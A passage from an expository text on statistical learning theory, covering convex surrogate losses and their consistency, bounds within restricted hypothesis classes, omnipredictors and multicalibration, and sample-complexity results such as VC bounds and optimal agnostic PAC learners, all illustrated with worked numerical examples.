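| Logistic loss | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | ln(η/(1 − η)) | ln 2 + η ln η + (1 − η) ln(1 − η) |
| Exponential loss | e^(−m) | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)) |

The last column compares the best score with the wrong sign to the best score overall. For these surrogates, the best score with the wrong sign is always zero or very close to it.

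Support vector machines train on the hinge loss, the boosting method AdaBoost on the exponential loss, and logistic regression and most neural network classifiers on the logistic loss. The squared error in the table is equivalent to ordinary least squares. Since y² = 1, (1 − ys)² equals (y − s)², which is four times the squared error of the prediction (1 + s)/2 when the labels are recoded as 0 and 1. All four surrogates are convex, so if the score is linear in the weights, any local minimum is a global minimum.

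### Why surrogates work when every function is allowed

Zhang (2004) and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) justified the practice for a learner that may choose any function. If the surrogate is *classification-calibrated*, driving its generalisation error down to the lowest possible value also drives the 0-1 error down to the Bayes error. Classification-calibrated means that at any input where η is not ½, a score of the wrong sign has a higher expected surrogate loss than the best score. Bartlett and colleagues showed that a convex surrogate meets this condition exactly when it is differentiable at m = 0 and has a negative slope there, a result that Kitagawa and colleagues restate.

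The reason for the test is short. Write φ(m) for the surrogate. At an input with label probability η, the score a has the expected surrogate value

ηφ(a) + (1 − η)φ(−a).

The slope of this expression at a = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η > ½ and φ′(0) < 0, the slope is negative, so a small positive score is better than a score of zero. By convexity, every negative score is at least as bad as zero, so the best score must be positive. If η < ½, the same argument with the signs reversed shows that the best score must be negative. When all functions are allowed, a single function can take the best score at every input, and its signs are the target's predictions.

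In practice a learner only gets close to the lowest surrogate value, and the theory also says how close is close enough. For the squared error, the excess surrogate error at x is (s(x) − (2η(x) − 1))². If s(x) has the wrong sign, this is at least (2η(x) − 1)², the square of what a wrong prediction at x adds to the 0-1 excess error. Averaging over inputs gives

excess 0-1 error ≤ √(excess squared error).

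For the hinge loss, the excess 0-1 error is at most the excess hinge loss, with no square root. An excess hinge loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees a 0-1 error within 0.01 of the Bayes error, whereas the same guarantee requires an excess squared error of 0.0001. The difference matters less if the labels are not too noisy. In the four-input example, |2η − 1| is at least 0.4 everywhere, so (2η − 1)² is at least 0.4 times |2η − 1|, and the excess 0-1 error is at most 2.5 times the excess squared error. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) proves linear bounds of this kind for the squared, logistic and exponential losses whenever η is always at least a fixed distance from ½.

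### What goes wrong in a restricted class

The argument depends on choosing the score at each input separately. Suppose instead that the scores must lie on a straight line. With equally common inputs and labels 0 and 1, the least-squares line is 0.19x, giving scores of 0.19, 0.38, 0.57 and 0.76. A threshold of ½ produces the rule t = 3, with an error of 0.425, but a threshold between 0.57 and 0.76 would produce t = 4, with an error of 0.275.

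The line 0.16x, thresholded at ½, gives t = 4 and is the better classifier. But its squared error is 0.211, compared with 0.204 for 0.19x, so least squares selects 0.19x. Squared error is lower when the line is closer to η, even where being closer makes no difference to the prediction.

The other surrogates do no better here. Logistic regression estimates the probabilities as 0.20, 0.37, 0.58 and 0.76, which again gives t = 3. The linear scores that minimise the hinge loss are −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1, which also give t = 3.

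With a single input variable, this is easy to fix. Every threshold rule corresponds to some cut of the line 0.19x, so the learner can keep the line, try each cut and choose the one with the lowest 0-1 error. A cut at 0.6 gives t = 4. With many variables the learner can still adjust the cut, but the weights may also be wrong, and changing the cut cannot correct them.

### The special place of the hinge loss

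A regulator who permits only threshold rules restricts which inputs may get the prediction 1, but not the scores behind the predictions, which need not be linear in the input. Kitagawa and colleagues ask which surrogate error functions still lead to the best permitted rule when only the predictions are restricted.

If every input gets the best score whose sign agrees with a given permitted rule, the surrogate error exceeds its minimum by a sum over the inputs where the rule disagrees with the target. Each of these inputs adds its frequency times the extra loss in the last column of the table above, whereas under the 0-1 error it adds its frequency times |2η − 1|. The two errors therefore rank all rules in the same order for every distribution if the surrogate's extra loss is proportional to |2η − 1|. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary, and that among the common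 surrogates only the hinge loss meets it.

If the four inputs have probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, with the usual label probabilities, the best threshold rule is now t = 2, with an error of 0.32, against 0.36 for t = 4. As before, choosing between them means comparing a mistake at input 2 (for t = 4) with one at input 3 (for t = 2).

| Error function | Added by t = 4 | Added by t = 2 | Rule with the smaller error |
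|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 error | 0.160 | 0.120 | t = 2 |
| Hinge loss | 0.160 | 0.120 | t = 2 |
| Squared error | 0.064 | 0.072 | t = 4 |
| Logistic loss | 0.033 | 0.039 | t = 4 |
| Exponential loss | 0.033 | 0.040 | t = 4 |

Squaring shrinks the 0.4 at input 2 to 0.16 and the 0.6 at input 3 to 0.36, so a mistake at the noisier input counts for too little relative to one at the other. Under the 0-1 error, the best rule switches from t = 4 to t = 2 when input 2 is 1.5 times as common as input 3, but under the squared error it switches only at 2.25 times. Between those two ratios, training on the squared error leads to the wrong rule, and a larger sample makes this mistake more certain.

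The set of all scores whose signs follow a permitted rule is not convex, so even the hinge loss may be hard to minimise over it. Learners usually restrict the scores themselves as well, and the guarantee can then fail. In the same population, the best linear scores under the hinge loss are again −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. They give t = 3, which is wrong 48% of the time.

Kitagawa and colleagues give two conditions under which restricting the scores does no harm. First, cutting any allowed score function at any level, not just zero, must produce a permitted rule. Second, for every permitted rule, the function that is +1 where the rule predicts 1 and −1 elsewhere must be an allowed score function. Linear functions fail the second condition because they cannot jump from −1 to +1. For threshold rules, non-decreasing functions with values between −1 and 1 meet both conditions. These functions also form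 a convex set, and minimising the hinge loss over them on a sample is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

Even so, the guarantee covers only an exact minimiser. Kitagawa and colleagues show this with two equally common inputs. The first always has label +1 and the second always −1, so a non-decreasing rule can get at most one right. The lowest hinge loss such a rule can reach is 1, which it does by scoring both inputs 0. Scores of −0.001 and 0.001 raise the loss only to 1.001, but both predictions are then wrong.

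### A class with the right rules but the wrong scores

All these failures occurred in classes that lack a target hypothesis. Cheng and Duchi show that a surrogate can fail even when the class contains one. They consider linear scores, which are weighted sums of several variables, and distributions for which some weight vector θ* predicts the more probable label at every input. For any direction θ* and any margin surrogate of the usual convex kind, they construct such a distribution. The weight vector that minimises the surrogate error on this distribution has a larger 0-1 error than θ* and is almost at right angles to it.

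The four-input example can show a mild case. Suppose the inputs are equally common and label 1 has probability 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 at inputs 1 to 4. The target is the threshold rule t = 2, which linear scores can produce. But logistic regression estimates the probabilities as 0.18, 0.48, 0.80 and 0.94, so it predicts 0 at input 2 and gives t = 3. The true log-odds do not lie on a line, so the estimates cannot all be exact, and the true probability at input 2 is close enough to 0.5 that a small error changes the prediction.

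Cheng and Duchi propose collecting several labels for each input and training on the majority vote. Data sets are often built this way already, with several people labelling each example. If three independent labels decide each vote in the example, the probabilities of a majority for 1 are 0.028, 0.648, 0.896 and 0.972. Logistic regression on the votes estimates a probability of 0.53 at input 2 and so gives t = 2. As the number of labels per input grows, the votes become almost noiseless, and scaling up the weights of a linear rule that classifies them all correctly makes the logistic loss arbitrarily small. Cheng and Duchi prove that the 0-1 error then converges to the Bayes error. Their theorem requires a class that contains a target and stays the same when its scores are multiplied by a positive number, a unique most probable label for each input, and a surrogate that tends to zero as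 the margin grows. The logistic loss meets this last condition, but the squared error does not, because it penalises large margins.

Majority votes can also mislead if the class does not contain a target. With the original label probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, votes over many labels per input are almost always 0, 1, 0, 1. Voting hides the fact that input 2 is noisier than input 3, so a mistake at either one counts equally. If input 2 is 1.2 times as common as input 3, t = 4 is the best threshold rule for new cases, but t = 2 makes fewer errors on the voted labels. Voting also discards the estimate of η, which a user who weights the two kinds of error differently would need.

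Aggregation helps most where no surrogate for single labels is consistent. Cheng and Duchi consider ranking three or more items when each label is only the outcome of a comparison between two of them. They prove that no convex surrogate for single labels is consistent for their measure of ranking error, even over all functions. Fitting scores by least squares to the items' win frequencies is consistent if each case has at least as many comparisons as there are items.

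### Bounds for a fixed class

The classical results concern all functions, but a learner can choose only from F. *H-consistency bounds*, where H is their inventors' symbol for the hypothesis class, relate the two errors within F. They account for the fact that there may be no function in F that gives the best score at every input.

For an error function d, the *minimizability gap* M_d(F) is the lowest generalisation error in F minus the error that would result if each input could have its own best member of F. When the members of F can take any score at any single input, as linear functions can, the gap equals the approximation error. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, note that it is in general smaller. For the 0-1 error and the squared error, the bound for such a class is

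er(f) − er(F) + M(F) ≤ √(er_sq(f) − er_sq(F) + M_sq(F)),

where er(F) is the lowest error in F and the subscript "sq" marks the squared error on the scale of the table of surrogates. For the hinge loss, the same inequality holds without the square root. The proof applies the inequality for a single input, as above, and averages. The gaps appear because they are exactly what separates the average of the single-input regrets from the regret against the best member of F.

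With linear scores and four equally common inputs, the gap is 0.10 for the 0-1 error and 0.267 for the squared error. The least-squares line has the lowest squared error in the class, so the first two terms under the root cancel and the bound becomes er(f) ≤ 0.275 − 0.10 + √0.267, or about 0.69. For the hinge loss the gap is 0.333, and the best hinge scores satisfy er(f) ≤ 0.508. Both bounds hold, since the actual error is 0.425 in each case, but neither is useful to someone who hopes for 0.275. Training cannot remove a positive gap from the right-hand side of the bound. Zhong calls the gap an inherent property of the class and the distribution, which a learner cannot hope to estimate or minimise.

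If the surrogate's gap is zero, a small surrogate regret within F guarantees a small 0-1 regret within F. The gap can be zero even if the approximation error is positive. For example, suppose F contains every function with scores between −½ and ½. Under the hinge loss, the best score at each input is then ½ or −½, and one function in F can take all of these values, so the gap is zero. The approximation error for the hinge loss is 0.325, because the best unrestricted scores would be 1 and −1. A wrong sign raises the expected hinge loss at an input by at least half of |2η − 1|, so the 0-1 regret is at most twice the hinge regret. An excess-error bound for the class of all functions would also have included the 0.325.

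Zhong derives such bounds for linear functions and for neural networks with one hidden layer, and proves that the main ones are tight, meaning that some distribution and some member of the class come as close to equality as we like. The bounds can therefore be used to compare surrogates for a given class. Smooth surrogates such as the logistic loss have square-root bounds, and the hinge loss has a linear one. But Mohri and Zhong point out that after T steps, gradient methods reduce the gap between a smooth convex error and its minimum in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for the hinge loss. The square root of 1/T is 1/√T, so the guarantee for the 0-1 error shrinks at the same rate in both cases.

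Mohri and Zhong's surrogate has both advantages, a linear bound and a slope everywhere. It falls in a straight line between margins of −1 and 1 and continues outside that range as a smooth curve. On CIFAR-10 images with deliberately corrupted labels, training with it gave 2.6% better accuracy than training with the multiclass logistic loss. Between −1 and 1 it is the hinge loss plus a constant, which is consistent with Kitagawa and colleagues' result that only the hinge loss preserves the ranking of rules. The bound still contains both gaps, which a better surrogate does not remove.

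### One predictor for several error functions

Sometimes we don't know at training time how serious each kind of mistake will be, or this differs between users. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, give the example of predicting whether someone has an infectious disease. How serious a mistake is depends on whether the prediction is used to decide if the person may go for a walk or if they may work in a nursing home.

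Thresholding one model of the label probability works for every cost only if the model recovers η, which the line 0.19x does not. For equal costs, thresholding the line gives t = 3. For a false-alarm cost of c = 0.15, the line is above 0.15 at every input, so the rule always predicts 1. Its error is 0.079, compared with 0.066 for t = 2.

Training a new linear model for each cost would help, and is sometimes necessary. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, an input has two positive coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the label is 1 with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The target for the cost c predicts 1 when (1 − c)x₁ ≥ c·x₂. This rule is linear for every c, but the direction of the dividing line changes with c. Thresholding one linear score at different values only produces parallel lines, so no single linear score gives the target for every cost.

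An *omnipredictor* is a way around this. Let p be a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, F a class, and 𝓛 a family of error functions. Gopalan and colleagues call p an (𝓛, F, δ)-omnipredictor if for every d in 𝓛 there is a function k_d such that

er_d(k_d ∘ p) ≤ (lowest er_d in F) + δ.

Here k_d ∘ p means applying k_d to p(x). For unequal costs, k_d predicts 1 when p(x) ≥ c. In practice k_d(p(x)) is close to the action that would be best if p(x) were the true label probability, so a new user needs neither the training data nor a new model. The label probability η is an omnipredictor with δ = 0 for every family and every class.

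In the four-input example, a cruder function also competes perfectly with F at every cost. Let p be 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, which replaces the values of η at inputs 2 and 3 with their average. Thresholding p at c gives t = 1 for c up to 0.1, t = 2 for c up to 0.45, t = 4 for c up to 0.9 and t = 5 beyond that. Each of these is the best threshold rule for its cost, although p differs from η by 0.25 at inputs 2 and 3.

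Gopalan and colleagues construct omnipredictors through *multicalibration*, a condition from work on fairness. The predictor splits the inputs into cells and predicts the average label in each cell. The split is multicalibrated if, within each cell, no member of F has more than a tiny covariance with the label. An algorithm can achieve this by splitting any cell where some member of F still correlates with the label. It needs only a weak learner, which finds a rule somewhat better than guessing whenever F contains a fairly good one. The proof that this predictor is an omnipredictor compares it with any member f of F inside one cell, for an error function that is convex in the prediction and does not change too steeply.

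1. Replace f(x) by its average over the cases with the same label. By convexity, this cannot raise the expected error.
2. Since f and the label have almost no covariance in the cell, the two averages are almost equal. So f does hardly better than some constant.
3. The best constant depends only on the average label in the cell, which is p(x), and k_d picks it.

Multicalibration is a stronger condition than the task requires. In the four-input example, threshold rules can separate any two inputs, so an exactly multicalibrated predictor must equal η. The cruder p above is not multicalibrated, because the rule t = 3 separates inputs 2 and 3 inside their shared cell and correlates with the label there. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove that an omnipredictor's average prediction need not equal the share of positives. They first show that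 if p is an omnipredictor, so is any function that lies between p and η at every input. If we raise p at input 2 from 0.45 to 0.7 and leave input 3 alone, the result still competes with F at every cost, but its average prediction is 0.5375, while the share of positives is 0.475.

Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction, so methods that achieve omniprediction through multicalibration use more examples than necessary. According to Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, reaching a multicalibration error of ε takes about 1/ε³ examples. Omniprediction takes about 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the complexity of the class and the error functions. For ε = 0.01, these rates give a million and ten thousand examples.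 The rate 1/ε² is also the usual one for competing with a class under a single error function, so handling a whole family of error functions takes surprisingly little extra data.

The first methods to reach this rate for broad families, including that of *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), returned randomised predictors, so two identical applicants could get different answers. Earlier deterministic methods needed far more data, with one bound growing like 1/ε¹⁰. Noarov and Roth remove the randomness from the predictions with almost no extra data. For each frequent input, their algorithm first estimates a narrow interval for the label probability and keeps the random predictions near it. It then fixes the random draws permanently. This does little damage because the predictions for frequent inputs have little randomness left and each rare input matters little.

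With more than two labels, the number of examples needed rises steeply. The algorithm in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) needs about 1/ε^(k+1) examples for k labels, or about a million for five labels and ε = 0.1.

An omnipredictor also need not belong to the class it competes with. In the two-coordinate example it cannot, since no linear score works for all costs. The learner is then improper, which matters if F expresses a legal requirement but not if F is only a standard of comparison. The predictor we obtained by raising p at input 2 to 0.7 is as good as the best threshold rule at every cost, but at c = ½ it predicts 0, 1, 0, 1, which the regulator would reject because it is not a threshold rule.

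## Getting close to the best hypothesis in the class from a finite sample

More data cannot reduce the approximation error. A learner with a finite sample usually also has an *estimation error*, which is the generalisation error of the hypothesis it returns minus that of the best-in-class hypothesis. The estimation error depends on the number of examples n, on how rich F is, and on whether the learner has to return a member of F. Below, unless stated otherwise, d is the 0-1 error, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means finding the exact minimiser of the training error, even where no fast algorithm for this exists.

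### Five rules and 4,240 examples

For one fixed hypothesis f, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the training error on n independent examples, written er_S(f), strays from er(f):

P(|er_S(f) − er(f)| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

ERM's choice depends on the sample, so we need the training errors of all M members of F to be accurate at once.

1. The probability that at least one of M events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). So some member of F has a training error off by more than t with probability at most 2Me^(−2nt²).
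2. Otherwise every training error is within t of the truth. Let f̂ be ERM's choice and f* the best-in-class hypothesis. Then er(f̂) ≤ er_S(f̂) + t ≤ er_S(f*) + t ≤ er(f*) + 2t. The middle step holds because f̂ has the smallest training error in F.
3. Setting 2Me^(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error is at most √(2 ln(2M/δ)/n).

For the five threshold rules, an estimation error of at most 0.05 with probability 95% requires n ≥ 2 ln(200)/0.05², or about 4,240 examples.

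In the formula, the sample size depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm. Suppose the bank considers every rule that approves an applicant if certain answers on the twenty-question form are "yes" and certain others are "no", regardless of the rest. There are 3²⁰ such rules, about 3.5 billion, and 20,530 examples are enough for all of them. The class of all functions on the form has 2 to the power of 1,048,576 members, and for it the same formula gives about 580 million examples.

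Far fewer than 4,240 examples are enough for the distribution in the four-input example. Only the rules t = 4 and t = 2 are within 0.05 of the best, and with 50 examples the probability that ERM picks one of the other three is below 4%. About 540 examples are enough for ERM to pick the best rule, t = 4, 95% of the time.

Most of the difference arises because the guarantee covers every distribution, including much harder ones. Suppose only input 2 occurs, and its label is 1 slightly more than 52.5% of the time. The rules t = 1 and t = 2 then have an error more than 0.05 lower than the other three, and ERM chooses correctly only if most of the labels in the sample are 1. It needs about 1,080 examples to have a 95% chance of choosing correctly.

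The remaining factor of four comes from the proof, which requires all five training errors to be accurate, although ERM only needs the best rule to beat each clearly worse one. The difference between two 0-1 errors lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality also applies to it. Using it to compare the best rule with each of the clearly worse rules, of which there are at most four, reduces the requirement to 3,506. The union bound is also loose, because it adds the failure probabilities as if the failures never coincided. Rules t = 3 and t = 4 differ at a single input, so their training errors tend to be too high or too low together.

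### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

If x is a real number such as an income, there are infinitely many threshold rules, so the union bound gives no guarantee. But on any n distinct incomes, these rules produce only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of predictions. A bound can instead use the number of patterns F can produce on a sample.

The *VC dimension* of F, written VC(F) and named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this. F *shatters* a set of inputs if the functions in F can label the set in every possible way, and VC(F) is the size of the largest set that F shatters. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single input above the lowest possible one, but never two inputs, because no threshold rule gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger. The class of all sixteen functions on four inputs has VC dimension 4, and linear rules on the bank's twenty answers have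 VC dimension 21. By a lemma that Sauer and Shelah each published in 1972, F produces at most (en/V)^V patterns on n inputs when n ≥ V, where V is short for VC(F).

To use this count, the proof compares the training error with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, instead of with er(f). Only the predictions on 2n inputs then matter, and the union bound runs over a finite number of patterns. This gives an estimation error of order √(V ln(n/V)/n). A refinement called chaining groups hypotheses by how similar their predictions are, so that near-duplicates hardly add to the sum, and removes the logarithm. The result, as Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, state it, is that ERM satisfies

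er(f̂) ≤ er(f*) + C√((V + ln(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for some constant C and every distribution.

Learning needs far fewer examples in the realisable case, where some member of F makes no errors. A hypothesis with an error above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). By the union bound, the chance that any such hypothesis in a class of M does so is at most Me^(−εn). For five rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 93 examples are enough, compared with 4,240 in the agnostic case. For fixed δ, four times as much data divides the bound on the error by four, but only halves the agnostic bound on the excess error.

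For infinite classes of VC dimension V, ERM's guarantee in the realisable case is of order (V ln(n/V) + ln(1/δ))/n. ERM's actual error can include the logarithmic factor. Suppose there are a hundred equally common inputs whose label is always 0, and F contains the rule "always 0" and the hundred rules that each predict 1 at exactly one input. This class has VC dimension 1. Until the sample contains every input, some rule with an error of 0.01 fits it perfectly, and ERM may choose that rule. Seeing all hundred inputs takes about 519 draws on average.

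### What no learner can beat

The rate √(V/n) is not due to a weakness of ERM or of the proof. We can show this by reducing learning to a simpler task, telling two distributions apart.

Suppose again that only one input occurs. Its label is 1 with probability ½ + γ under one distribution and ½ − γ under the other. Predicting the less likely label gives a regret of 2γ. Let α and β be the probabilities that the learner predicts the wrong label under the first and second distributions. Its regret, averaged over the two, is γ(α + β). The learner predicts 1 with probability 1 − α under the first distribution and β under the second, and these probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of the sample. So α + β is at least 1 minus that distance, which for n labels is at most about 2γ√n. Choosing γ = 1/(4√n) makes the average regret at least about 1/(8√n),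 and the larger of the two regrets is at least the average.

This two-point argument is due to Lucien Le Cam. Patrice Assouad's version handles richer classes by using V equally common inputs that F shatters, each with its own coin whose direction is unknown. For every combination of directions, the target is in F, and each coin appears only about n/V times in the sample. The regret is then at least about ⅛√(V/n), which is 0.0057 for linear rules on the bank's form and 10,000 loans. The argument doesn't assume that the learner's output is in F, so it applies to every learner.

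The coins in this construction are nearly fair, which suggests that learning should be easier when label probabilities stay away from the decision threshold. Kamalaruban and Williamson make this precise for unequal costs, where the threshold is c. Write m for the smaller of c and 1 − c. They assume that F contains the target, that V is at least 2, and that η(x) is always at least h away from c. Every learner then has a worst-case regret of at least

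K · m · min(√(mV/n), mV/(nh)),

where K is an unspecified positive constant.

The first term in the minimum applies when h is at most √(mV/n), and the second applies when h is larger. With equal costs, V = 21 and n = 10,000, this threshold is about 0.03. If no applicant's label probability lies between 0.47 and 0.53, the bound falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Unequal costs also lower the bound. The bank that loses ten times as much on a default as it forgoes on a good borrower has c = 10/11 and m = 1/11, and at h = 0 its bound is about a thirteenth of the one for equal costs. Part of the reduction comes from the smaller scale of the losses, because a bank that refuses everybody makes only the cheaper mistake and never loses more than 1/11 on a case. The rest comes from the labels near the threshold, which are 1 about ten times in eleven. They vary less than a coin toss, so it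 takes fewer examples to tell whether the probability of a 1 is above or below the threshold.

The assumption that F contains the target matters a great deal here. In the four-input example, every η is at least 0.2 away from ½, but t = 2 and t = 4 are nearly tied if input 2 is about 1.5 times as common as input 3. Which threshold is better then depends on a small difference in input frequencies. A learner that must return a threshold rule has a worst-case regret of order 1/√n, however clear-cut the labels are.

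### Leaving the class

An improper learner can avoid that choice. In the four-input example, such a learner can predict the majority label sampled at each input. With 100 examples its expected error is below 0.19, while no threshold rule has error below 0.275, so its estimation error is negative. This works because there are only four inputs and many examples of each, unlike on the bank's form.

Improper learners can also help when the sample is too small to learn the target. Under the squared error, averaging several predictions is better than picking one of them at random, by exactly the variance of the predictions:

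er(average of the f_k) = average of the er(f_k) − E[variance of f_k(X) over k].

If the label is a fair coin toss and F contains only the constants 0 and 1, each constant has an error of ½, but their average, the constant ½, has an error of ¼. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, use this effect of averaging to explain a known gap. For M hypotheses with values between 0 and 1, every learner that returns one of them has a worst-case estimation error of order at least √(ln M/n), while suitable averages achieve an error of order ln M/n. With M = 5 and n = 10,000, these expressions are 0.013 and 0.00016.

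For the 0-1 error in the realisable case, a learner can avoid the extra logarithm by returning a rule outside F. For some classes, no *proper* learner, meaning one that always returns a member of F, can avoid it. In 2016 Steve Hanneke found the first improper learner with the optimal rate (V + ln(1/δ))/n, but its construction was complicated. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that a very simple learner also achieves this rate. It splits the sample into three equal blocks, runs ERM on each, and takes a majority vote of the three resulting rules. The vote is wrong at an input only if at least two of the rules are wrong there. In the example with a hundred inputs, this requires two blocks to miss the same input and ERM to choose the rule for that input both times.

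Their bound on the error is 10⁷ × (V + ln(1/δ))/n. With V = 1 and δ = 0.05, it drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only at about 40 million examples. They prove the rate without trying to find a realistic constant.

### One bound for every best-in-class error

The rates V/n and √(V/n) are the two ends of a scale. In between lie classes whose best member makes some errors, but few. Write L for the error of the best-in-class hypothesis. Hanneke and colleagues give ERM's guarantee, up to a constant factor, as

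er(f̂) ≤ L + √(L(V ln(1/L) + ln(1/δ))/n) + (V ln(n/V) + ln(1/δ))/n.

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, published in August, construct a learner without either of the logarithms that multiply V. With probability at least 1 − δ,

er(f̂) ≤ L + 2·10⁸ × (√(L(V + ln(48/δ))/n) + (V + ln(48/δ))/n).

The learner needs to know neither L nor δ. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A lower bound that goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi says that for every learner, and every L and V within natural limits, there are a class with VC dimension V and a distribution with best-in-class error L such that, with probability at least δ,

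er(f̂) ≥ L + c × (√(L(V + ln(1/δ))/n) + (V + ln(1/δ))/n),

where c is a fixed positive constant. At L = 0 the two bounds give the realisable rate, and at a constant L the usual agnostic one.

To show what ERM loses, the entries compare the bounds at V = 21 and n = 10,000, as before, without the constants and the terms in δ. They do not predict actual errors.

| Best-in-class error L | Optimal bound on the estimation error | ERM's bound |
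|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.040 |

Hanneke and colleagues show that, for L in a wide middle range, the factor √ln(1/L) is unavoidable for every proper learner on some classes, so a better analysis of ERM cannot remove it in general. In the V = 1 case of their construction, for example, there might be a hundred inputs whose label is always 1, with F containing the hundred rules that wrongly predict 0 at exactly one input. One input is slightly rarer than the others, and the best rule is the one that errs there. With 10,000 examples, a typical input appears about 100 times, give or take 10, but the least frequent of a hundred equally common inputs will appear only about 75 times. A truly rarer input, with an expected count of 90, is therefore hard to identify. The largest chance shortfall grows with the number of inputs,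 which produces the logarithm. An improper learner could avoid the problem by predicting 1 everywhere.

The same paper contains the first learner to beat ERM in this sense. It searches for two nearly optimal hypotheses that often disagree. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so the inputs on which they agree form an easier problem. The learner treats the two groups of inputs separately. Its bound has the right first term, but the second term includes a factor of ln⁵(n/V), which is about 8,900 for the bank.

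### How the optimal learner works

Mathiasen and colleagues build on a method that predicts one hidden label at a time. Each possible labelling of the sample and the new case together is a corner of a cube with one dimension per case. When all labels but one are known, two corners remain, joined by an edge. A prediction rule puts an arrow on every edge, pointing to the corner it predicts. If we hide each label in turn, the number of mistakes for a given true labelling is the number of arrows that leave its corner.

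With inputs 2 and 3 of the four-input example, the cube is a square with corners 00, 01, 11 and 10. Threshold rules can produce all of them except 10. If both arrows at 10 point away from it and the other two point to 01, the resulting rule makes no mistakes when the true labelling is 01, one when it is 00 or 11, and two when it is 10. The best threshold rule makes one mistake on 10. Because there are four edges, the mistakes over all labellings add up to four whichever way the arrows point. The directions affect only how those mistakes are divided among the labellings, and a good learner puts them on labellings that no member of F fits well.

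The main theorem about the cube says that some arrangement leaves each corner with at most

ρ + 120√(Vρ) + 7202V

departing arrows, where ρ is the number of mistakes that the best member of F makes on that labelling. The coefficient 1 in front of ρ is the difficult part. An earlier arrangement by Philip Long had a coefficient of 15, which is harmless when L is close to zero but useless when L is 0.1.

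The arrangement comes from fitting the best member of F to a random half of the cases, hiding the other half, and recording how often the fit is wrong at each case when that case is hidden. Two labellings that differ only at a hidden case give the same fit, which is wrong there for exactly one of them. The two error rates on each edge therefore split its single mistake into shares that add up to 1. Hall's theorem, a classical result about matchings, then turns the shares into arrows.

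This controls the average number of mistakes, and two more steps turn it into a classifier with a high-probability guarantee. The learner trains on the first k examples, then on the first k + 1, and so on up to 2k − 1, where k is about n/3, and averages the resulting predictions into a score between −1 and 1. It then chooses the threshold on the score that makes the fewest mistakes on k fresh examples. A plain majority vote could double the error, which does not matter when L is zero but otherwise would leave an error of up to 2L.

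The constant 2·10⁸ makes this result mainly of theoretical interest. For threshold rules on the real line, with L = 0.275 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the estimation error falls below 1 only at about 9 × 10¹⁶ examples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gave a useful guarantee for the five rules with 4,240. The method is also impractical to run as described, since the cube for a hundred cases has 2¹⁰⁰ corners. The constant is an artefact of the proof, and the learner may do far better than its bound, but the bound does not justify replacing ERM.

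The technique also helps in learning partial hypotheses, where ERM can fail. A *partial* hypothesis is undefined on some inputs, for example those too close to a dividing line, and an undefined prediction counts as a mistake. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) combines the averaging and cutting steps with a new leave-one-out predictor. The resulting learner comes within ε of the best partial hypothesis after a number of examples proportional to (V + ln(1/δ))/ε². ERM needs the same order of examples for ordinary classes. The best earlier bound for partial classes was larger by a factor of ln²(V/ε).

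### When memorising examples helps

The proof of the lower bound of order √(V/n) relies on labels chosen by coin tosses. It fails if the inputs determine the labels, which is when memorising examples can help.

Ben-David and colleagues relate the benefit of determinism to the *diameter* K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two members of F disagree. When K is infinite, determinism hardly helps, and the number of examples needed still grows like 1/ε². When K is finite, they prove that about K^(1/3)V^(2/3)/ε examples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors and terms in δ, and that some classes need this many. The best earlier bound, from 2014, was K/ε.

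For a class of only two rules, their combination of ERM and memorised labels has an explicit bound:

n ≤ 8(K^(1/3) ln(4/δ)^(2/3) + 2 ln(4/δ))/ε.

For rules that differ on 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, this is about 28,400 examples at ε = 0.01 and 284,000 at ε = 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality for two rules, which allows noisy labels, gives 59,900 and 6 million respectively.

The proof for two rules takes the inputs on which they disagree and uses the share of them, weighted by frequency, that the better rule labels correctly. If this share is well above one half, Hoeffding's inequality shows that ERM will probably pick the better rule. If it is close to one half, ERM may pick the worse rule, but the resulting loss is small and the memorised labels make up for it. For the lower bound, Ben-David and colleagues spread a little probability over a great many inputs, so that most never appear in the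 sample, and fix each input's label in advance by flipping a slightly biased coin. Memorising does not help with the unseen inputs, and the sample contains too few of the inputs to determine which way the coins are biased.

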